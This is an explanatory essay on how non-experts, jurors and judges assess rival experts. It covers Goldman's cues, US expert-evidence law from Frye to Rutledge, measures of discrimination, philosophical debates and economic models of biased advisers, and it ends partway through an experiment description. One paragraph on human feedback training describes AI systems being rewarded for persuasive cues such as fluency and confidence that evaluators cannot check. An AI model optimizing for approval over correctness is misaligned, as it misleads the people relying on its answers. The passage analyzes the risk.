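# How non-experts and judges evaluate claims from more knowledgeable experts

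## What it means to judge someone who knows more than you

Non-experts regularly have to decide whether to believe someone who knows more than they do. Patients do it when a surgeon recommends an operation, and jurors do it whenever a case depends on science. Plato raised the problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and legal scholars have studied how well people judge experts. AI researchers have taken up the question more recently, because some AI systems now exceed the knowledge of the people who check their work.

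A juror might hear a lawsuit from an electrician who has lung cancer and blames the fluid in the transformers he used to repair. One toxicologist testifies that a chemical in the fluid probably contributed to the cancer. Another, with similar degrees and equal confidence, testifies that no sound study links the chemical to lung cancer. The juror has never studied toxicology and cannot run her own experiment, but she has to vote at the end of the trial.

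### Novices, experts and cues

The juror is a novice, someone who cannot settle a question from their own knowledge and must rely on someone who claims to know. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on choosing between rival authorities, defines an expert by truth instead of reputation, as someone who has far more true beliefs in a field than most people and the skills to work out true answers to new questions in it. Having slightly more true beliefs than most people is not enough, since most people may be badly wrong. Goldman considers someone who has read all the research but still backs the wrong answers an expert only in a weak sense. The juror cannot tell whether either toxicologist meets the stronger standard, so to her both are "putative experts".

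When two toxicologists disagree in court, a third toxicologist could judge between them more easily than a juror could, because he could compare their statements with his own opinions. The juror has no opinions on toxicology that she would trust. She is in a similar position when two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime she did not see, but Goldman points out that she can then find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. She needs some equivalent check for the toxicologists.

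A novice has to judge an expert's claim by cues, which are things she can observe and treat as signs that the claim is true, such as credentials, confidence, agreement among experts or a track record. Goldman sorts the possible cues into five kinds of evidence. A cue helps only to the extent that it correlates with the truth. For example, a toxicologist's confident manner is worth noticing only if toxicologists are more confident when they are right.

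A novice can directly check some of what an expert says. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. An *exoteric* statement lies outside the field, and the novice may be able to check it, immediately or later. She cannot understand some esoteric statements because she does not know the vocabulary, and she understands others but still cannot verify them.

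The U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) contains examples of both. Robert Joiner, an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia, worked with his hands and arms in transformer fluid, some of it contaminated with industrial chemicals called PCBs, and later developed small-cell lung cancer. A layperson could establish that Joiner had smoked for about eight years, that both his parents smoked, and that one study his experts relied on, of Norwegian cable workers, never mentioned PCBs. But the experts also cited infant mice that developed "alveologenic adenomas" after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. Most jurors would not know what that tumor is. Even after an explanation, they would not know whether a tumor in an infant mouse is evidence about a different cancer in a grown man. This second difficulty is harder to resolve, because a novice can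 know every fact an expert cites and still be unable to tell how strongly the facts support the conclusion.

### How expert evidence reaches a jury

No jury heard Joiner's experts, because the trial judge excluded them. In American courts, each side normally chooses and pays its own expert witnesses, known as party experts. If the other side objects, the judge decides whether an expert may testify, a decision lawyers call gatekeeping. The jury then decides how much of the admitted testimony to believe. In a trial without a jury, the judge makes both decisions.

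Judges have used several tests to decide whether to admit expert evidence. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of lie-detector evidence because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. Federal and state courts widely adopted that standard. According to the National Academies and Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for US judges, a trial judge under *Frye* could essentially count how many scientists in the relevant field accepted a technique.

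*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) made the judge's job much harder. The plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects, and the trial court had excluded their evidence for want of general acceptance. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance could no longer be the only test. Judges must themselves find it more likely than not that an expert's methods are reliable, and the Court offered five factors to help them:

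- whether anyone has tested the theory or technique, or could test it;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards and controls govern its use;
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it.

No factor is decisive and the list is not complete. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that the majority was asking trial judges to become "amateur scientists", which implies that the judges who screen expert testimony are novices too.

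In *Joiner*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that appeals courts should overturn a trial judge's ruling on an expert only for abuse of discretion, a deferential standard. It also held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. Justice Stevens dissented on the handling of the evidence, arguing that the majority had rejected the studies one at a time, even though an expert may properly weigh them together.

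The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended gatekeeping to every kind of expert. After a tire blew out and a passenger died, an analyst proposed to testify that the tire was defective because he had found fewer than two of the four signs of misuse on his own checklist. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony. It said that judges may apply the *Daubert* factors to engineers and other non-scientists where those factors reasonably measure reliability. It also said that experts should show the same intellectual rigor in court as in their ordinary practice.

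Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now covers most of this. The original 1975 rule let a qualified expert testify if specialized knowledge would help the jury. Rulemakers added reliability requirements in 2000 and tightened the wording in 2023. Under the current text, reprinted in Trial Magazine (2025), the party offering the expert must show that four things are more likely than not: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Rulemakers made the 2023 change because some courts had been leaving juries to decide whether the data were sufficient and the methods reliably applied.

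Lawyers still disagree about how closely judges should scrutinize expert testimony. In the Second Circuit's *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026), families claimed that acetaminophen (the active ingredient in Tylenol) taken during pregnancy had caused autism or ADHD in their children. The trial judge excluded all five of their original experts. The appeals court ruled that three should have been allowed to testify because they were qualified, used accepted methods, and took a position on a question that scientists disagree about. *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, a litigation attorney's commentary (Alexander, 2026), objects that the court asked whether the methods were generally accepted when it should have asked whether the experts had applied them reliably and had enough evidence. Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits* reports that the court has since refused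 to reconsider.

Even strict gatekeeping leaves jurors to judge experts who know more than they do. The side offering an expert does not have to prove that the expert is right, and the National Academies and Federal Judicial Center stress that judges may admit two experts who contradict each other if both used reliable methods. Gatekeeping removes some bad testimony, but the testimony that remains includes the disagreements that are hardest for an outsider to resolve. Some appeals courts also warn trial judges not to call a witness an "expert" in front of the jury, because jurors might take the word as the court's endorsement and use it as another cue for whom to believe.

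In France, Germany and many other civil-law countries, by contrast, the court usually appoints the expert, who reports to the judge and owes no duty to either side, though the parties can challenge the report and submit opinions of their own. This removes the most obvious reason for bias, but a judge who hears from only one expert may never learn that another competent expert would have disagreed. The court then faces the novice's problem earlier, when it chooses whom to appoint.

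### Measuring how well a novice judges

Judging experts well is different from trusting them, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose three novices each hear 100 expert claims, half of them correct, and accept or reject each one.

| Novice | Correct claims accepted (of 50) | Incorrect claims accepted (of 50) | Total accepted | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 45 | 90 | 50 |
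| Ben | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Carla | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80 |

Ana trusts experts far more than Ben does, but neither did better than a coin toss. Only Carla shows discrimination, the ability to tell correct claims from incorrect ones. Psychologists often measure discrimination as *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of correct claims a person accepts, *F* is the share of incorrect claims they accept, and *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Carla's *H* is 0.8 and her *F* is 0.2, so her *d′* is about 1.7. For Ana and Ben, *H* equals *F*, so *d′* is zero.

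The number of right decisions can mislead when most experts are right. If 90 of the 100 claims were correct and everyone kept the same habits, Ana would make 82 right decisions and Carla 80. Ana would score higher because she believes nearly everything, but she would catch only one of the ten errors, while Carla would catch eight. Similarly, a study in which every expert is right can show that an impressive résumé makes people more trusting, but not that it makes them better at judging claims.

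Calibration, a separate measure, is how closely a person's stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove correct. Of the 50 claims Carla accepted in the table, 40 were correct, so if she said she was 80% sure of each, she was well calibrated. If she had said 99%, her discrimination would have been the same but her calibration would have been poor. Someone who answered "50%" to all 100 claims would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between two toxicologists.

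### Where the right answer comes from

All of these measures require knowing which claims were correct, and trials seldom provide that knowledge. In *Rutledge*, the Second Circuit said it was not deciding whether acetaminophen causes autism or ADHD. Nobody else has settled the question either. In 2021, a group of 13 authors and 78 signatories urged caution about using the drug in pregnancy, and other scientists and medical bodies replied that the evidence did not justify the warning. The Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the question periodically since 2014 but has been unable to determine causation, and ethical limits rule out many of the most informative experiments. If a jury eventually reaches a verdict, no one will be able to check whether it is correct.

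Questions about a single person are harder still. Joiner claimed that without the PCBs his cancer would have come many years later, if at all, but nobody can observe what would have happened if he had never touched the fluid. Similarly, a patient who recovers after an operation does not find out whether she would have recovered without it. This is why economists class much medical treatment as a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Researchers who study real verdicts often resort to comparing them with another opinion, such as the trial judge's. This measures agreement rather than accuracy, since two novices can make the same mistake.

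Forensic science is a partial exception, because researchers can test examiners on samples whose source is already known. In *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, Koehler (2018) argues that such testing is how we learn whether a method works, and that most forensic methods have had too little of it. The public assumes they have had enough. When Koehler showed 322 Americans eligible for jury service three false statements about the scientific backing for forensic methods, more than four in five believed each one. In another study he cites, people estimated the chance of an examiner's error in five forensic fields, and their median answers ranged from 1 in 100,000 for document examination to 1 in 10 million for DNA. In 2016, a panel of presidential science advisers found only one properly designed study of firearms comparison, and its estimated error rate was 1 in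 66. The fields differ, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but they strongly suggest that people trust forensic methods far more than the evidence supports.

In the laboratory, a researcher can choose a question with a known answer, give participants conflicting advice and count how often they side with the correct adviser. This makes discrimination measurable but sacrifices realism, because participants usually have little at stake and little time, and there may be no cross-examination. People also tend not to go to court over questions with settled answers.

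### Human feedback training

Many AI developers routinely put people in the novice's position when they build their systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators typically compare two answers from an AI system and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the system so that its answers score highly on those predictions. The training therefore rewards approval, which mostly matches correctness when evaluators can check the answers. When the system knows more than they do, as it may with a long proof or an unusual diagnosis, evaluators have to rely on cues such as fluency, confidence and apparent thoroughness. If they rate like Ana, accepting correct and incorrect answers equally often, their ratings don't help distinguish true answers from false ones, and the training will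 strengthen whatever else earned the approval. A toxicologist may polish her manner over a few dozen trials, but RLHF can adjust a system's answers against many thousands of human judgments, so a cue that was a fair guide to the truth at the start may be a poor one by the end.

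## Philosophical arguments about whether a novice can choose between experts

### Hardwig's case for blind trust

Philosophers disagree about whether a novice can ever have good grounds for preferring one expert to another. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, started much of the debate by listing things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, and sometimes he doubted he had the ability. He believed in relativity although he could not follow the mathematics. Physicists rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number.

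Hardwig concluded that a rational layperson usually defers to experts. A patient can object to what her doctor tells her, but only someone with medical training can judge whether the objection is good. By asking the right questions, she may expose a few quacks, but only the obvious ones. She can ask other doctors to recommend a cardiologist, but then she is relying on even more experts. If even the best experts disagree, Hardwig grants that she has no method for deciding between them. She must either suspend judgment or choose on a basis that she admits is not rational. A juror has to vote, so she cannot suspend judgment for long. In a later paper (1991), Hardwig described trust in experts as "blind".

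He also held that an expert's word is evidence only that the expert knows the subject, not evidence for the claim itself. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this view but agrees that people depend on experts. Almassi's position fits ordinary reasoning about probability. If a toxicologist is more likely to call a chemical harmful when it is harmful than when it is safe, her saying so raises the probability that it is harmful.

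Goldman wanted to show that trust in experts need not be blind. He imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver may reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. What a listener learns about a speaker can therefore change whether it is reasonable to believe a claim, even if the listener cannot check the claim itself. Some philosophers hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, but that principle does not help a juror choose between two toxicologists who contradict each other. She needs information about the toxicologists, and Goldman suggests five sources: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, their interests and their track records.

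### The experts' arguments

Goldman distinguishes direct from indirect justification by argument. A juror has direct justification for a toxicologist's conclusion if she has good reason to accept the premises and to think that they strongly support the conclusion. She will rarely have such reasons, as the mouse studies in *Joiner* illustrate. For indirect justification, she infers from how the experts argue that one of them probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

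Goldman calls the relevant kind of performance "dialectical superiority". Suppose one toxicologist cites four studies and a second offers a specific rebuttal to each. The second then cites three other studies, and the first has no answer to any of them. A juror cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but can see that only the second expert responded to the other's evidence, and the best explanation may be that the second expert knows the subject better. Goldman distinguishes this from debating skill, which can make a weak case sound strong. He allows that quick, smooth answers may suggest that an expert has already thought through the other side's points, but he considers them a much weaker sign because a well-coached witness can give them too.

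Other philosophers doubt that a juror can separate the two. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, argues that a juror who counts every rebuttal may score a quack as highly as a real expert, while a juror who counts only good rebuttals needs to be an expert herself. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to look better than genuine experts every time unless the experts are also skilled debaters. These objections seem right about rebuttals, which are easy to produce, but silence may be more informative. If a well-funded side has had months to answer a damaging study and offers nothing, a juror can reasonably suspect that it has no good answer.

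Demeanor is easier for a juror to observe than the structure of an argument, but it may be even less reliable. Brewer, in the 1998 law review article *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, lists it with credentials and reputation among the signs that judges and jurors fall back on. Goldman reports that Brewer considers demeanor especially untrustworthy where people can sell it at a high price, as in adversarial legal systems. When lawyers can shop for witnesses with a calm, assured manner, both sides will hire them, and jurors will hear correct and incorrect testimony delivered with the same assurance. Confidence might still be informative where nobody is paid to display it, and psychologists have tested this in experiments on advisors.

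Brewer argues more broadly that people who do not understand the aims and methods of science cannot justify a choice between competing scientists, so any choice they make is "epistemically arbitrary". He imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody who cared about the answer would ask twelve non-mathematicians to listen to both groups and decide, yet Brewer thinks courts do something disturbingly similar. Verdicts that depend on such choices are often arbitrary too, he argues, and so violate a legal value he calls "intellectual due process".

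Whether a novice can choose between experts non-arbitrarily depends largely on how good a reason the choice requires. Goldman asks only whether a novice can justifiably give one expert more credence than the other. By that standard, a juror who understands none of the science still chooses reasonably if she sides with a toxicologist because nearly every other toxicologist agrees with him. Brewer would require her to understand why the science supports him, which few jurors could do.

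### Agreement among other experts

The value of agreement depends on how the experts came to agree. Suppose that a juror has no idea whether a chemical causes cancer, so she starts with even odds, and that a toxicologist is right 80% of the time on questions like this. The toxicologist is four times as likely to say that the chemical causes cancer if it does (0.8) as if it doesn't (0.2). If he says that it does, multiplying the even odds by this likelihood ratio of four gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

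If a second toxicologist agrees, the juror should multiply again, but by a ratio that takes account of the first opinion. Writing *H* for the claim, *X* for the first expert and *Y* for the second, the ratio is

*P*(*Y* believes *H*, given that *X* does and *H* is true) ÷ *P*(*Y* believes *H*, given that *X* does and *H* is false).

If *Y* is also right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of *X*, the ratio is again 4. If *Y* copies *X*, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. If *Y* is a colleague who checks *X*'s work, the ratio is between 1 and 4. In the table, this colleague is assumed to endorse 95% of *X*'s correct claims and 60% of the incorrect ones.

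| Who supports the claim | Ratio for the second opinion | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | none | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| An expert and a follower who copies | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| An expert and a colleague who checks the work | about 1.6 | about 6.3 to 1 | 86% |
| Two independent experts | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

Goldman uses this reasoning to show that a novice should not simply side with the view that more people hold. However many followers agree with a guru, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, just as a rumor does not become more credible when a fourth person repeats it. Even someone who goes along with *X* only 40% of the time adds no evidence if he is just as likely to do so when *X* is wrong as when *X* is right.

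A minority of experts can therefore be more likely to be right. Suppose ten experts support a claim, nine of them copying the tenth, while two independent experts reject it. If the three who formed their own opinions are each right 80% of the time, the supporters' evidence favors the claim by 4 to 1, and the opponents' evidence counts against it by 16 to 1. The claim is probably false, at odds of 4 to 1, although its supporters outnumber its opponents five to one. Goldman similarly says that he would not trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists, because he assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders.

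Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that the general principle is false and that opinions can add weight without being independent. He argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A copied opinion could add weight if the follower chose carefully whom to copy. Suppose a novice thinks an expert is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time), so she gives his claim a 70% chance of being true. She then learns that a former colleague of the expert always defers to him, and that this colleague would defer to 80% of good experts but only 20% of poor ones. She should now give the expert an 80% chance of being good and his claim an 82% chance of being true, even though the colleague has never looked at the question.

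Goldman's calculation leaves this out because his novice already knows that the second person is a follower and has already decided how far to trust the first. The guru's disciples would not support Coady's point if they would have followed any guru. Coady accepts that Goldman's principle points toward something important, and he uses economists' work on information cascades to explain it. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones chose. After a few similar choices, it can be rational to ignore one's own information and choose the same, so many people may agree because of what the first two or three happened to know. Coady ends with a qualified defense of siding with the larger number of experts.

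To apply any of this, a novice has to know how the experts reached their opinions. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that she may presume they did so independently until she has reason to doubt it. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field have often been influenced by the same third person. He thinks a novice can still expect some independence among scientists, because they have reasons to criticize each other's work. She may therefore be right to follow them when nearly all of them agree. When the numbers are closer to even, she often has no good basis for following the larger group.

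Levy thinks that even a large consensus is hard for a novice to evaluate. Climate contrarians admit that most climate scientists disagree with them but blame "groupthink". An outsider cannot easily refute this, because good scientists do depend on each other. A biologist, for example, accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust and gives up on lines of research that her colleagues have abandoned. Telling healthy dependence from herding takes detailed knowledge of the field, and the healthy amount may be different for glaciologists and computational linguists.

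### Credentials and other appraisals

A novice can also ask what third parties think of each expert. Goldman counts degrees, professional accreditation and work experience as evidence of this. He treats them as a kind of agreement, because the people who award a degree confirm that the student has mastered what they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore no more reliable than the judgment of whoever awarded it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals have plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

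Credentials also reflect an expert's past work and may not show whether the expert is reliable now. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, who became famous as a virologist and later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal does not show that other experts agree with a paper, because reviewers accept work that they find important and well argued even if they think its conclusion is wrong.

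The most serious difficulty is that both sides of a lasting dispute usually have credentials. Levy notes that Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Suppose that in one type of dispute, 70% of the experts who are right have an elite credential, and 50% of those who are wrong have one. If only one of two opposing experts has it, that expert has a 70% chance of being right. If both have it, each has a 50% chance, the same as before the novice checked their credentials. Lawyers know this and can choose witnesses who have the credential.

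Grundmann still thinks that credentials provide a starting point. A novice who relies on agreement among experts must first know who the experts are, so the method is circular unless she has another way to identify them. He proposes that she first identify experts by their membership of the scientific community and then look for consensus among them. This works only if the community rewards competence and tolerates dissent. She should withdraw her trust if she learns that it has stopped doing so, as happened in the Soviet Union when the state backed Trofim Lysenko's mistaken theory of heredity. The proposal seems reasonable for questions on which scientists agree, but it cannot help a juror when scientists are divided.

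### Interests and biases

Goldman considers an expert's interests relatively easy for a novice to discover. If only one of two experts has a motive to mislead, and the novice has no other evidence, she should trust the other expert more. An expert with such a motive may mislead without lying. For example, a witness whom defense lawyers regularly hire needs to perform well to keep being hired, and may come to believe what she is paid to say.

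Goldman cites a 1999 study of published analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38% had unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap does not prove that the companies' analyses were wrong, since companies may choose to sponsor work on drugs they already expect to do well.

Hardwig observed that evidence of bias matters more to laypeople than to experts. A scientist can test a biased colleague's argument directly, while a layperson has to decide whether to trust it. But evidence of bias helps laypeople little if both experts have a conflict of interest, which is normal when each side pays its own expert. Laypeople are also unlikely to notice a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding, and then the agreement of other experts in the field will mislead them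 too.

Levy adds that interests are hard to compare. Climate contrarians may have industry funding, but they reply that climate scientists need grants and want prestige, and Levy concedes that such incentives distort research. Sponsors can also hide their influence. The tobacco industry paid for legitimate research into causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Each study could be honest, so a novice who looked only for false results would have missed that the program as a whole drew attention away from cigarettes.

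### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who cannot judge an expert's present claim presumably could not have judged the earlier claims either, but Goldman answers that a statement can be esoteric at one time, so that only specialists can assess it, and exoteric at another, when anyone can. In 2000, only people with specialized knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people do not.

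Similarly, a car owner may not know what is wrong with her engine but can tell whether it runs after a mechanic has worked on it. Because there are thousands of possible faults and remedies, a mechanic is unlikely to succeed repeatedly by luck. Goldman adds that a novice who has identified a few real experts in this way can also trust people they have trained or recommended. Credentials and agreement among experts then have some support that does not depend on another expert's word.

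Novices often have no usable track record by which to judge an expert. Goldman admits that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to investigate how often each witness has been right. Grundmann points out that fields such as history and philosophy make few predictions, and that many scientific predictions come true only in laboratories, where laypeople cannot follow the results. Even a visible success may not show that the expert's advice was right. Levy notes that if new brake pads work well, the mechanic was competent to fit them, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. Forecasts about public policy are even harder for a novice to check, because experts may disagree about what happened. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, but others have found that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions.

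Huang, in *Track Records*, shows that deferring to those with the best records can make a group less accurate, even when the records are complete and correct. In Huang's computer simulation, scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin, updates an estimate with some random error, and predicts the next toss. Everyone can see how well everyone else has predicted. When the scientists relied only on their own tosses, the best records increasingly belonged to those with the most accurate beliefs. When they also adopted some of the opinions of whoever had the best record so far, average accuracy fell, and being recognized for a good record became a much poorer guide to who was right.

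Some scientists had good early records through luck, and the others moved toward their opinions. Soon everyone believed much the same thing, so later predictions could no longer separate the good scientists from the rest. Average accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting anyone's record. Having half of them choose their informants at random also helped, but less. The simulation suggests a risk in trusting whichever scientist other scientists most admire. It is about scientists judging each other, so it does not show that a layperson would do badly by checking records herself. Huang also discusses a similar model in which people learn slowly whom to consult. Its result is much more hopeful, so the speed at which reputations form may be important.

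### Should novices stop trying?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2011 that ordinary citizens can judge scientific testimony well enough for democracy to rely on it. Her criteria use public information, much of which she thought "a simple Google search" would turn up. One is a hierarchy of expertise, in which a PhD outranks a master's degree, an active researcher outranks someone who only holds a PhD, and a winner of major grants and awards ranks higher still. Citizens can also look for signs of dishonesty, such as a history of fraud, cherry-picked evidence, misrepresentation of opponents or evasion of peer review, and check whether the experts have reached a consensus. Anderson thought people fail to identify reliable experts mainly because something, such as political division, discourages them from applying the criteria, and she proposed more dialogue across party lines.

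Levy agrees that the criteria pick out real signs of reliability and that people already use them, but he denies that novices can use them to settle a serious dispute. Philosophers call an expert who passes judgment on a question in someone else's field an "epistemic trespasser" and regard such judgments as unreliable. A virologist, for example, may know little about the economic costs of a lockdown. Levy argues that a novice who decides which side has the better arguments, the healthier consensus or the more serious conflict of interest is also trespassing, with even less training.

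Levy argues that the criteria for choosing between experts extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts a leading university will trust a climate scientist who works there. A climate skeptic may check credentials just as carefully but trust different institutions, and more checking would not correct the mistake. Levy therefore recommends changing novices' surroundings so that signs of trustworthiness match reliability more closely, instead of searching for better advice to give them. He compares this to the trade associations and regulations that developed when people began buying from strangers and could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation.

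Levy's argument is strongest for long public disputes, because disputes that last tend to be ones that easy checks have failed to resolve. But a dispute that is new to a novice may already be familiar to experts. A patient with an unfamiliar diagnosis may be choosing between two treatments that specialists compared years ago, and learning what most of them now recommend could help her a great deal. Levy would point out that she still has to trust the medical profession. Goldman would reply that the profession has earned some of this trust through treatments whose success patients could see for themselves.

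Anderson and Levy also make different assumptions about how people behave. Anderson assumes that most people could apply the criteria reliably if they were willing to, while Levy assumes that a skilled imitator can usually defeat the criteria. Philosophical argument can show which cues would help a careful novice under stated conditions, but not which cues jurors and patients actually use or how often those cues lead them to the expert who is right.

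## Economic models of competing experts and a laboratory test

Economists usually assume that experts will mislead a listener when it benefits them, and then work out how much the listener can still learn. Three well-known models give different answers, mostly because they differ in their assumptions about whether experts can lie and what experts are paid for.

### Statements that cost nothing

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser who knows more than a decision maker and wants a somewhat different decision. The adviser can say anything, true or false, without penalty, and the decision maker cannot check it. Economists call this "cheap talk".

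Suppose a juror has to award an injured man between $0 and $100,000 and considers every amount equally likely to be right. A medical expert knows the right amount but sympathizes with the man and wants the award to be $10,000 higher. If the juror believed exact figures, the expert would say $60,000 when the truth was $50,000. If she subtracted $10,000 to correct for this, the expert would say $70,000 to still get $60,000. No exact figure can be credible, because the expert always gains by raising it.

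A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the expert says only whether the right amount is above or below $30,000, and the juror awards the middle of the stated range, which is $15,000 or $65,000. If the right amount is exactly $30,000, the expert wants an award of $40,000, which is equally far from both, so he is indifferent between the two statements. If the right amount is lower, he prefers the $15,000 award, and if it is higher, he prefers the $65,000 award. He therefore tells the truth about which range the amount is in.

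Lecture notes from Columbia University derive the general rule for a simple case like this one. If the expert wants the award to be higher by *b*, each range has to be 4*b* wider than the one below it. If *b* is $10,000, only two ranges fit, with widths of $30,000 and $70,000. If *b* is $2,000, five fit, with widths of $4,000, $12,000, $20,000, $28,000 and $36,000. Once *b* reaches $25,000, only one range fits, and the juror learns nothing. Without advice, her award would be wrong by $25,000 on average. Advice from the expert with the $10,000 bias reduces this error to $14,500, and advice from the expert with the $2,000 bias reduces it to $6,600.

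Sobel and Crawford proved that credible statements take this form under fairly general conditions, and that under some further assumptions the decision maker does better when the adviser's preferences are closer to her own. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in part of the proof, but the result still holds. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) show that an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants can reveal everything, while she can learn nothing from an adviser whose interests are directly opposed to hers.

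The result assumes that the expert faces no penalty for lying, so only shared interests can make his statements credible. It also assumes that the juror knows how biased he is. She will discount useful testimony if she overestimates his bias, and he can mislead her if she underestimates it.

### Facts that experts can withhold but not invent

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) changed the first assumption. In their model, an interested party can withhold facts but cannot invent them, because the decision maker can verify whatever she hears.

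A suspicious decision maker may then need only one expert. Suppose a plaintiff's expert has a test result that rates harm from 1 to 10 and can withhold it. If the result is 10, he will show it. A juror should therefore assume that a missing result is 9 or lower, which gives an expert with a 9 a reason to show his, and so on down the scale. This reasoning works only if the juror knows that the test exists and which result the expert would prefer. A juror who doesn't think to ask about the test will learn only what the expert chooses to show her.

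Competition can protect this less sophisticated juror. Suppose anyone who knew all the facts would award $60,000, but the defense has presented only the facts that favor it and the juror is leaning toward $40,000. The plaintiff's expert can then gain by presenting the rest. If she were leaning toward $80,000, the defense's expert would have the same reason to speak. One side or the other gains by revealing more until she settles on $60,000, so she reaches the right award without knowing what was missing or who was hiding it.

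This works because, for any wrong decision, at least one side would prefer the right one and can prove the facts that lead to it. It can fail when both sides want to hide the same thing. For example, two companies competing to supply a hospital may both keep quiet about a side effect their drugs share. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in some settings a decision maker needs both competition and sophisticated skepticism.

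The model also requires the decision maker to draw the right conclusion once she has all the facts. Competition between experts can bring out those facts, but a novice often still lacks the knowledge to interpret them, as with the mouse studies in *Joiner*.

### Paying advocates to search

Both models assume that the experts already have the information. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who should gather it. They compared one neutral investigator with two advocates, each paid to promote a different cause.

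Suppose a regulator can tighten the limits on a chemical, loosen them or leave them alone. One search might find evidence for tightening them, and another might find evidence for loosening them. Each costs $3,000 and has a one-in-four chance of success. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the regulator leaves the limits alone, just as if neither had succeeded. The regulator cannot observe how hard anyone searched and can base pay only on the final decision.

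An advocate for tighter limits wins if her search succeeds and her opponent's fails, which has a probability of ¼ × ¾, or 3/16. A $16,000 bonus for winning is therefore worth $3,000 to her on average, just enough to pay for the search. The same is true of her opponent, so the regulator expects to pay $6,000 for both searches.

A neutral investigator has a weaker reason to do the second search, because it may cancel out the first. If he earns a bonus whenever the limits change, he has a 4/16 chance of earning it with one search and a 6/16 chance with two. The second search adds only 2/16, so the bonus has to be $24,000 to justify spending another $3,000. The regulator then expects to pay $9,000 for the same two searches. In general, if a search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, an advocate needs a bonus of *K* ÷ [*x*(1 − *x*)] and a neutral investigator needs *K* ÷ [*x*(1 − 2*x*)].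 When *x* is one half or more, no bonus will persuade a neutral investigator to do both searches. He also has a reason to hide evidence, since if both searches succeed he can collect the bonus by reporting only one of them.

The crucial assumption is that pay depends on the decision, not the evidence. An investigator who could earn a fee for each sound piece of evidence would have no reason to stop halfway. However, Kim (2014) found that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents even when pay depends on the information provided. The model probably describes lawyers better than expert witnesses, since US rules generally forbid paying an expert according to the verdict. It also assumes, as Milgrom and Roberts do, that the decision maker understands the evidence once someone has found it.

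### An experiment with known answers

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a later theoretical paper, treats being free to lie without consequence and being unable to lie as the two ends of a continuum. Court testimony falls between them, because a witness can lie but risks a perjury charge or a damaged reputation. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) tested several points along this range in the laboratory. They used two-choice math problems from the SAT, a US college admissions test, because these have known right answers, unlike most cases that opposing experts argue about in mock trials.

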